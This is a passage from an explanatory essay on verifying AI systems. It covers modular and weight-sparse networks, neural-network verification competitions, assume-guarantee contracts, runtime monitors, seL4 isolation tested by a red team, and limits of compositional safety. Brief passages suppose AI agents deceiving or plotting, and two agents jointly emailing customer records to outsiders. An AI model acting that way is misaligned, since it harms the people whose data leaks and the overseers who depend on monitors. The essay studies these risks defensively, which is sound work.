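256 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 2,096 bits

Another version has an intermediate block that feeds both an animal part and a colour part. It has 208 weights and 10 parts and connections:

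208 × 8 + 10 × 16 = 1,824 bits

If the colour part doesn't actually need the intermediate block, cutting that connection saves 8 weights and one connection without changing what the classifier does:

200 × 8 + 9 × 16 = 1,744 bits

The shortest description is also the one that shows that the model handles animals and colours separately.

A shorter description can still be harder to understand. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a new split improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as many bits as it adds to the explanation of the parts. In the example, the last step shortens the description by 80 bits and makes nothing harder to explain.

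The DBPedia-14 split seems to do poorly on this measure. Written out separately, its 14 modules are about seven times as long as the original network. Even if they share one copy of the weights, the description has to include 14 masks in addition to the network. The split would have to make the network much easier to explain to justify the added length, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether it does.

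How hard a part is to explain depends on who is listening, and nobody can yet measure it automatically. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code in which the descriptions that people find easy are also short. Compression would then necessarily improve explanations, but only because the choice of code assumes that short and easy go together. They motivate this choice with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is still unknown whether the measure picks out better splits of real models.

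### Training with very few connections

Developers can train a network to have separable parts instead of searching for them in a finished network. The idea dates back to at least 2018, when *Modular Networks* described a method that learns a set of modules together with the rule for choosing between them. The method worked on language modelling and image classification, but the paper left larger problems to future work.

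In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the number they kept gradually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons.

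To test whether this produced separable parts, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every node outside it frozen at its average activation. A node here is a single neuron or a channel carrying a single number, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

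The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least under this test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test, in which nodes outside the circuit take values from other inputs instead of their average, is harder to pass.

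The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. The model uses that value to choose the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict a failure. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, and it estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one open bracket among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long enough nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar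 ability. The explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit, which is good evidence that it was right.

The parts are still not separable in the way engineering modules are. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and some parts that Gao and colleagues left out of the description add another 1,217. Replacing the bracket counter would probably disturb other behaviour too. In circuits for harder tasks, many nodes still do more than one job. But individual weights do seem easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense on their own, far more than in dense models.

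### Training small verifiable models alongside a large one

Weight-sparse training makes a network easier to understand, but doesn't certify anything about it. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, train for separability with verification in mind. They combine a large network with several small ones to make yes-or-no decisions. Each network outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the final answer is

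y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, x_large)

The answer is therefore yes whenever at least one network outputs yes. The neurons in the small networks are also either on or off, so a program can convert each network into a binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart of yes-or-no questions that covers every possible input. A computer can then quickly check, for example, whether the diagram's output ever depends on gender.

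Suppose a small network that provably ignores gender accepts a loan applicant. It would also accept the applicant if only their gender were different, so the final answer would still be yes, whatever the large network does. As with the pump's cut-off, this argument doesn't require looking inside the large network.

Brassart and Simon report that they can formally analyse more than 94% of decisions on some standard benchmarks without losing accuracy. But their method covers only positive decisions. If every small network outputs "no", the system uses the large network's output, which may depend on gender. So the guarantee would protect applicants who got a loan but not those who were refused, even though the refused applicants have more reason to want that protection.

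A verifiable decision can also be wrong. The large network can't correct a small network's mistaken yes, so Brassart and Simon penalise such mistakes more heavily during training. A heavier penalty reduces these mistakes, but the small networks then cover fewer decisions. In a preliminary experiment on a diabetes dataset, the small networks still had a false-positive rate of 27% in one of the better settings.

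### Does the cost fall with scale?

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a widely used chip, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip only about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower units. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed hardware could not close the gap completely, because it would need extra space for wiring.

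When Gao and colleagues made their model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller, so larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability. However, their training method still does much of its computation on the full matrices, including the zeros, so wider models also take more compute to train. The better trade-off doesn't show that the extra compute needed relative to a dense model goes down as models get wider.

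They had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge and the computation required as substantially greater than for ordinary training.

A less compute-intensive option may be to limit how many neurons are active at once and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons allowed to be active in each. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active on any token. The labels of these neurons scored 0.866 for interpretability, compared with 0.605 for a dense model of equal ability and 0.5 for guessing. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the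 probability the model gave its predicted word. The median was 12 neurons.

Because the parts of this model are known, Korznikov and colleagues also used it to test the tools from the previous section. The output directions that a transcoder found had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, while those that a sparse autoencoder found averaged 0.47.

They estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction loss. That figure compares sparse models with each other. The gap with dense models was larger, since their main sparse model was eight times as wide as the dense model that matched it. They point out that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts on each token, already widen their layers by a factor of 8 to 64 without a proportional increase in computation. This makes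 the approach look practical, but the estimate comes from 35 small models of the same depth, so we can't tell whether the trade-off would hold in a large one.

The time needed to convert a small verifiable network into a decision diagram rises steeply with the number of inputs. For a network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons, Brassart and Simon measured conversion times of 0.018 seconds with 5 inputs, 3.5 seconds with 15, and about 45 minutes with 25. Their benchmarks are small tables of data about people, such as passengers on the Titanic. A larger main network wouldn't slow the conversion, but the small networks would then have to cover most of the decisions in a harder task while staying just as small.

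Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope instead to use them as simpler models for study, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, or to explain a narrow but important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception. To link a sparse model to an existing dense one, they train it together with "bridges", small add-ons that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, intended to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

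## How is a system certified from separately verified components?

An AI system that acts in the world includes sensors, ordinary software and machinery as well as a neural network. On the composition route, engineers verify each component separately, then combine the results using contracts, which state what each component assumes and guarantees.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write a contract as ⟨A, M, P⟩. It means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

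If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ with M₂, P⟩

Here "true" means that no assumption is needed. If M₁ has property P whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then the two together have property P. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Many safety properties of a system follow from its parts in this way, but not every property does.

### A car that brakes for obstacles

Suppose a car has a distance sensor and a braking controller with these contracts:

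- The sensor assumes clear air. It guarantees that every reading is within 2 m of the true distance.
- The controller assumes that readings are within 2 m of the true distance. It guarantees that the car stops within 40 m of the point where the sensor first reports an obstacle.

If the sensor first reports a stationary obstacle at more than 42 m, the obstacle is really more than 40 m away, so the car stops before reaching it. If the first reading is 41 m, the obstacle could be only 39 m away, and the proof does not establish that the car will stop in time. The engineer can replace the sensor with any other that meets the same bound without redoing the controller's proof. The result still depends on clear air, which no component of the car can guarantee.

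Suppose fog makes the sensor read 50 m when the obstacle is 35 m away. Both contracts are still correct, because the sensor's contract never covered fog and the controller would still stop the car within 40 m if its readings were accurate enough. But the sensor no longer guarantees what the controller assumes, so the rule doesn't apply. The car may still stop in time, but nobody has proved that it will. Only results that don't rely on the sensor still hold, such as a proof that pressing the brake pedal always overrides the controller.

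Engineers could recover a guarantee by proving a weaker contract for the sensor in fog, such as accuracy to within 6 m. They would then have to prove again that the controller stops within 40 m with these poorer readings, and the guarantee would begin at 46 m instead of 42 m. Alternatively, the car could detect fog and slow down.

### How to prove a contract for a neural network

If the controller is a neural network, a verifier has to prove its contract for every input the assumption allows. Most verifiers do this by bound propagation, which starts with a set of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, limits on the values the neurons can take. The interval calculation for the pump controller was the simplest version of this method.

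Intervals can be very loose. Take a network with two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives:

- first neuron: 0 to 1
- second neuron: 0 to 1
- output: 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1

As in the pump example, the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

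It helps to record each bound as a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the output is x − x = 0, which is exact. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the ReLU has a bend and no single line matches it, but two lines can enclose it:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any α between 0 and 1

The output is then at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this bound can reach 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½ it is ½ for every x. A program can search for the best slope. Splitting the range at 0 removes the remaining error. Below 0 both neurons output 0, and above 0 both output x, so the difference is 0 in each half.

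*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and splitting. Exact answers can take a lot of computation because splitting can double the number of cases for each neuron that may fall on either side of its bend, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million cases. The difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more of these undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

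### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers give each program a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams entered and α,β-CROWN won on a set of 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. It won again in 2026 against twelve other programs, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track. These are some of its results from 2026:

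| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within a set range | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the right label | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice is correct in a given range of situations | 186 | 139 | 47 |
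| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | The plan breaks the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 200 | 127 | 33 |
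| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels, or to all of them, don't alter the label | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 94% is inflated because almost a third of the questions concern the sentence filter, which has only 4,000 parameters. Even VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2025 benchmarks, has fewer parameters than Pythia 160M, one of the smaller research models on which researchers tested sparse autoencoders.

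A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for VGGNet-16 but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear functions than ReLU networks do, and these are harder to enclose between straight lines. The comparison isn't quite fair because the benchmark's designers had removed the transformer problems that a simple method could solve.

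Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but some of them may be wrong. The designers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

For the composition route, the range of inputs these properties cover matters more than the size of the networks, because a component's contract has to cover every input the component may receive. Each of the 18 proofs about VGGNet-16 covers only slight variations of one photograph, so another photograph would need a new proof. The proofs that come closest to covering every input are about networks that take only a few numbers. The collision-avoidance networks take five, and the small control systems have two to six.

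The sentence filter takes richer inputs. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only what happens after that. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so the 662 refutations don't mean that the filter fails on 662 real sentences.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One image classifier in the 2026 competition was meant to keep the same label under any change of up to 2 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label stable for 66.0%. A similar network, meant to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and the correct label was provably stable for 35.5%.

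### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no such errors. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This is impressive, but few people would want to rely on a safety proof only because no one has found an error in the AI-written program that produced it. One longer-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to require programs to output a certificate whenever they report that a property holds.

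Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. A property that holds only narrowly in exact arithmetic can therefore fail when the network runs. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the conditions exactly, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on which software runs the network.

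### Driving a track one segment at a time

Even a small, verifiable controller can be hard to certify as part of a moving system, because errors in the bounds also build up over time. If a car starts in a known region, a verifier can calculate a region that must contain it a moment later. That region is usually a little larger than necessary, and after many steps the calculated region may include a wall that the car would never hit.

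Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, dealt with this by splitting a drive into short segments. They used a simulation of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car that steers by lidar, which measures distances to the walls with laser beams. The tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, and turns of 90 or 120 degrees to the left or right. Each segment has an entry region, which serves as its precondition, and an exit region, which serves as its postcondition. They had to prove two things:

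- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
- The exit region of every segment lies within the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

A car that starts in an entry region can therefore safely complete any sequence of these segments, however long. Turing's proof about his factorial routine had the same structure, with single instructions in place of segments.

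The regions have to be small for this to work. The track is 1.5 m wide, but the entry region that Ivanov and colleagues' program found is only 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, and the car must point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. They enlarged the region slightly for the final proof. They trained the controllers to bring the car back to about the same position at the end of every segment.

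The car has a separate steering network for each type of turn and another network that predicts from the lidar which segment the car is in. The prediction can be wrong, since a sharp corner beyond the lidar's range looks like a straight. The proof therefore covers the behaviour of all the networks together, including wrong predictions. Splitting the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks, some much larger, to drive one complete track, and none finished a lap.

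Ivanov and colleagues divided the proof for each of the four turns into 1,000 subproblems, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. That adds up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days if each core of their 80-core machine worked on one subproblem at a time. Only about 5% of the time went into calculating bounds for the neural networks. Much of the difficulty came from the lidar, because when a beam might hit either of two walls, the verifier has to consider both cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of beams. The researchers therefore simulated 21 beams instead of the full sensor's 1,081.

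The controller acts only every tenth of a second, and the car moves 24 cm in that time. Including this in the model increased the number of subproblems per turn from 20 to 1,000. The resulting guarantee covers an open-ended set of tracks, but only for a simulated car at a fixed throttle, with no other traffic. To apply it to a physical car, someone would have to show that the tyres, the sensor and the walls behave as the model assumes.

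### Monitoring what nobody can prove

Cameras are harder to model than lidar, because no one can list every image that rain, low sun or a dirty lens might produce. So Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and its network out of the proof. Their case study is a taxiing system in which a network estimates the aircraft's position on the taxiway from camera images. In terms of the rule at the start of this section, M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and M₂ is the camera with its network. They calculate what M₂ would have to do for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

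The first step is to check that the system is safe with perfect vision, which reveals any faults in the controller. A program then works backwards from the accident, marking every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or could leave it before the network's next report. Finally, it forbids reports that lead to a marked state. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of reports except those that could cause an accident.

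Suppose the taxiway has five lanes, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. The controller moves the aircraft one lane right when the network outputs "left of centre", one lane left when it outputs "right of centre", and otherwise keeps it in its lane. If the network wrongly outputs "left of centre", an aircraft in lane 2 goes off the edge, but one in lane 0 only moves to lane 1. The weakest assumption therefore forbids only "left of centre" in lane 2 and "right of centre" in lane −2, which is much less than requiring the network to be correct.

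The proof still requires showing that the camera and its network satisfy this assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They propose instead to check the assumption with a monitor while the aircraft is moving. A monitor with access to the true lane could enforce the weakest assumption exactly, but the aircraft has a camera network because its true position is unknown. The monitor may therefore have to rely on the network's outputs alone, which makes it stricter.

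In the five-lane example, suppose the aircraft starts in lane −1, 0 or 1, and the monitor has no record of which. Two reports of "left of centre" in a row would take an aircraft from lane 1 off the taxiway, so the monitor has to block the second report. The block is unnecessary if the aircraft started in lane −1 or 0, because it would have stayed on the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues use data on the network's past errors to estimate how often a monitor would intervene. After the monitor blocks a report, the aircraft also needs a safe action to take, such as braking to a stop.

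A newer aircraft-taxiing benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a second neural network instead of a camera. This network generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark joins this generator to the taxiing controller so that verifiers can treat the two as one network with four inputs. The task is to prove that the output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers could then use in place of the network in a proof about the aircraft. α,β-CROWN and eight other programs answered all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. They don't apply if a real camera records something else, such as glare that the generator never learned, so a monitor might still be needed.

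### Keeping the components apart

All these arguments assume that components affect one another only through the channels in the design. In the braking example, a hacked music player must not be able to send commands to the brakes. On an ordinary computer this is hard to guarantee, because an attacker who takes over one program can often use flaws in the operating system to reach the others.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part that controls access to the processor and memory. Its developers proved, with a computer checking every step, that its roughly 10,000 lines of code do what the specification requires. They also proved that it keeps programs apart unless the system's designer gives them a way to communicate. The most prominent test of this approach was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved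 two aircraft, a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, explains that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

At the start of the programme, a "red team" of professional hackers took over the systems remotely and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked (DARPA, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers used a flaw in a quadcopter's video camera to break into the aircraft, which ran conventional software. They then overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it to their own base.

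The HACMS teams verified only part of the software on the new versions. They used programming languages that rule out common security flaws, and generated much of the final system from a verified model of its architecture. According to *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' timeline of the project, the quadcopter's flight controller ran on another small operating system, eChronos, for which the team had proved some properties. A second computer used seL4 to run the communication and encryption software alongside an ordinary Linux system. The Linux system was unverified, and the team gave the hackers access to it as a starting point for their attack.

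Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the hackers might have interrupted the camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi connection, but they could not reach the flight controls or the encryption software. For the helicopter, the red team wrote a virus that could enter through a USB port for flight data. At the end of the programme they attacked the helicopter again in flight, with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which the helicopter completed its course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

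A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since it shows only what these hackers could do in the time they had. The proof covers every attack that goes through the kernel's code, but it assumes that the processor behaves as specified, that some low-level code such as the start-up routine is correct, and that devices with direct access to memory can't bypass the kernel. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. And the kernel enforces whatever channels the designer sets up, even if the designer made a mistake.

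DARPA's later PROVERS programme aims to make these methods less dependent on specialists by building automated proof tools for ordinary software developers (Collins Aerospace, 2024). Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team had completed a first integration of seL4 into drone software that includes mission management, collision avoidance and autonomous behaviours.

Isolation doesn't make a component's output correct. The Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point. If attackers controlled the camera, seL4 could stop them from rewriting the flight software, but not from sending false coordinates through a channel the designers had allowed. It also couldn't stop a neural network from sending wrong coordinates because it had misjudged the position. A safety argument for such a system would therefore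 also need a proof that the coordinates are correct or a monitor that checks them.

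## When do safe parts make a safe whole?

Both routes depend on reasoning from the parts of a system to the whole. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this reasoning often fails, because people can understand a system's parts and how they fit together without understanding the system. He knew how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, how to code and train a neural network from scratch, and how all these pieces connect, but he didn't understand what goes on inside a trained network.

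He made the same argument about being a mere tool. A transistor has no goals and isn't trying to trick anyone, but if an AI with goals is possible at all, engineers could build it from transistors. He allowed an exception for alignment, because well-intentioned agents might form a well-intentioned group if each could predict how its actions affect the whole. People in large organisations usually can't do this, and neither could limited AI agents that each handle a small piece of a problem.

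Wentworth was criticising plans that divide the work into very small pieces, though nobody proposes to trust an AI because its transistors are trustworthy. One plan was to hire 10,000 researchers to explain one small circuit each, which is the decomposition route on a large scale. Another was to split a task into subtasks simple enough for a person to oversee, which resembles the composition route with oversight in place of proof. As the number of pieces grows, more of the difficulty lies in combining them. For example, a person could confirm that every logic gate in a computer works correctly while the computer runs a malicious program.

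### Replies to Wentworth

One reader replied that supporters of these plans already accept that understandable pieces don't necessarily make an understandable whole. The reader argued that engineers can choose to combine pieces in ways that keep the whole understandable, as in existing systems that are enormously complicated yet well understood. This reader saw the remaining work as more engineering than research, and thought the real obstacle might be that equally powerful opaque systems are much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand today's large systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

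Another reply was that whether the whole is safe depends on the interfaces between the parts. If the parts interact only in simple, expected ways, even a fairly large network of them is unlikely to plot against anyone. People who want to divide tasks among many workers presumably think ordinary language is a good enough interface. Wentworth thought it obviously wasn't. People rarely disagree about what "tree" means, but clients often fail to explain to a seller what they want.

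In Wentworth's example, chip designers and compiler writers work to specifications, which together give good reason to believe that the computer performs the multiplications and additions that define the network. But nobody wrote the weights to a specification, so we have no similar assurance about what they do. The example refutes the inference that a whole has a property because each part has it, but an argument from contracts doesn't need that inference. In the braking example, nobody showed that the distance sensor was "safe", only that it was accurate to within 2 m in clear air.

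### Never and eventually

Invariants, conditions that hold at every moment, carry over most reliably from components to the whole system. Assume-guarantee reasoning can establish them even when two components depend on each other. Suppose a pump's controller keeps the pressure below 10 bar at each step, provided a relief valve has worked at every earlier step. The valve works at each step, provided the pressure has been below 10 bar at every earlier step. If either component ever failed, there would be a first step at which this happened. But both assumptions would have held at every earlier step, so both components would have worked at that step too, which is a contradiction. Therefore neither component ever fails. This argument requires each component to rely only on what the other did at earlier steps. If they relied on each other at the same step, they could both fail together.

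This argument fails for progress properties, which state that something eventually happens, because there is no first moment at which such a property is broken. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues) describes a simplified version of a real chip in which this matters. A requesting module and a responding module each keep their messages in a two-place queue and handle them in order. The requester's queue is full, and the requester can't clear the first item, half of a data transfer, until the other half arrives. The responder holds that other half but must deliver another message first. The requester has no room for that message, so both modules wait forever.

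The designers wanted to prove that the requester eventually accepts every message and that the responder eventually sends the second half of every transfer. Each property holds if the other does, so a verifier that checks each one by assuming the other will pass both, even though the combined system gets stuck.

Agarwal and colleagues exposed the fault by setting deadlines. They gave the requester 8 clock cycles to accept a message and tried different limits for the responder. With a limit of 9 cycles or fewer, the responder's proof failed. With 12 or more, the requester's failed, and with 10 or 11, both did. Other limits for the requester gave similar results. A missed deadline happens at a definite moment, so the argument about the first failure works again. Sound rules for proving "eventually" also exist, but the user must order the properties so that they can't support each other in a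 circle.

### How three secure programs leak a secret

A system can leak secrets even when every proof about its parts is correct. A system satisfies noninterference if secret inputs don't affect what a public observer sees. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that joining systems that each have a property of this kind can produce a system that lacks it.

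UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a computer-security course, has an example with three programs. Hughie reads a secret bit and has no outputs, so it can't reveal anything. Louie and Dewey have no inputs, so they have no secret to reveal. Each program satisfies noninterference on its own. Now Louie and Dewey each get a buffer through which they can send messages to Hughie. Each buffer holds one message, and a sender has to wait while its buffer is full. The programs then do the following:

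- Louie sends a message, sends a second one, and then writes 0 to a public output.
- Dewey does the same, but writes 1.
- Hughie collects one message from Louie if the secret bit is 0, and one from Dewey if it is 1.

Suppose the secret bit is 0. Louie and Dewey both fill their buffers with their first messages and wait. Hughie collects Louie's first message, which makes room for the second, and Louie writes 0. Dewey keeps waiting and never writes 1. If the secret bit is 1, Dewey writes 1 and Louie keeps waiting. The public output therefore always matches the secret bit.

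Hughie passed on the bit without sending a message, because emptying a buffer lets the sender continue. The check of Hughie alone did not account for this effect. If the buffers could never fill up, Louie and Dewey would both write their digits whatever the secret was, and this leak would disappear. The general problem is feedback, where a component that receives messages can also influence the sender. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over when there is no feedback. They also gave a way of joining systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

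McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why the usual theory of composition doesn't cover properties such as secrecy. A single run is enough to check whether the pressure stayed below 10 bar, but secrecy depends on what else could have happened. Suppose a machine prints a random digit whatever the secret digit is. In some runs the two digits match, but this reveals nothing because they could have differed. If an engineer removes all the runs in which they differ, the machine prints the secret every time, although it does nothing it couldn't do before. Joining components can also remove runs, because only those in which the components' behaviours are compatible remain.

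Some stricter forms of secrecy do carry over from the parts to the whole. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described one called restrictiveness, and McLean proposed a simpler one, separability. But a strict property can also forbid systems that leak nothing. The UC Davis lecture gives the example of a system that does nothing but pass public data to users with security clearance, which strong noninterference, another property that carries over, would forbid.

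### Two harmless agents

AI agents can combine abilities in a similar way. If one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but can't read the records, together they can email the records to a stranger. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can produce a forbidden result together even when each lacks something needed to produce it alone. Franco and Gershenson (2026) also conclude, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe as a group.

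Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but argues that no improvement to the components can solve the problem. That is too strong if the components have contracts. The email agent's contract could assume that it never receives customer records, and an engineer would then notice that the first agent doesn't guarantee this. Spera replies that contracts check a fixed system against a stated property, whereas his method calculates everything that a growing set of abilities could achieve. The calculation is fast, but someone must first list which abilities combine and what they produce.

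Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several abilities at once. These combinations of abilities are ordinary, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

### The arithmetic of many parts

Even when a property does carry over, small doubts about the parts can add up. Suppose a system needs all of its 1,000 components, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of the time that all of them work is

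0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Components that share a power supply, or networks trained on the same data, may not fail independently. Without independence, an engineer can still use the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one component fails to the sum of the separate chances. Here that sum is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

This bound rules nothing out, since no probability is greater than 1. The system works 99.9% of the time if all the components always fail together, but it never works if no two ever fail at the same time, because one of them is always broken. To guarantee that the system works 99% of the time without assuming that failures are independent, the engineer would need components that each work 99.999% of the time.

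If each of 1,000 contracts has a valid proof, all 1,000 hold. Doubt accumulates across whatever nobody has proved, such as whether each sensor is still as accurate as its contract assumes. It also accumulates in the decomposition route. If an explanation of a model relies on 50 labels, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 22%. The explanation might still hold with one or two wrong labels, but its readers wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

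Backups improve these figures. If either of two independent components is enough, and each works 99.9% of the time, both are broken only one millionth of the time. But extra parts can also cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

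### Accidents in which nothing fails

All of this arithmetic assumes that a system fails only when one of its parts does. But Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design of the system and in how its components interact. She therefore thinks that safety depends on controlling those interactions and that reliable components are not enough.

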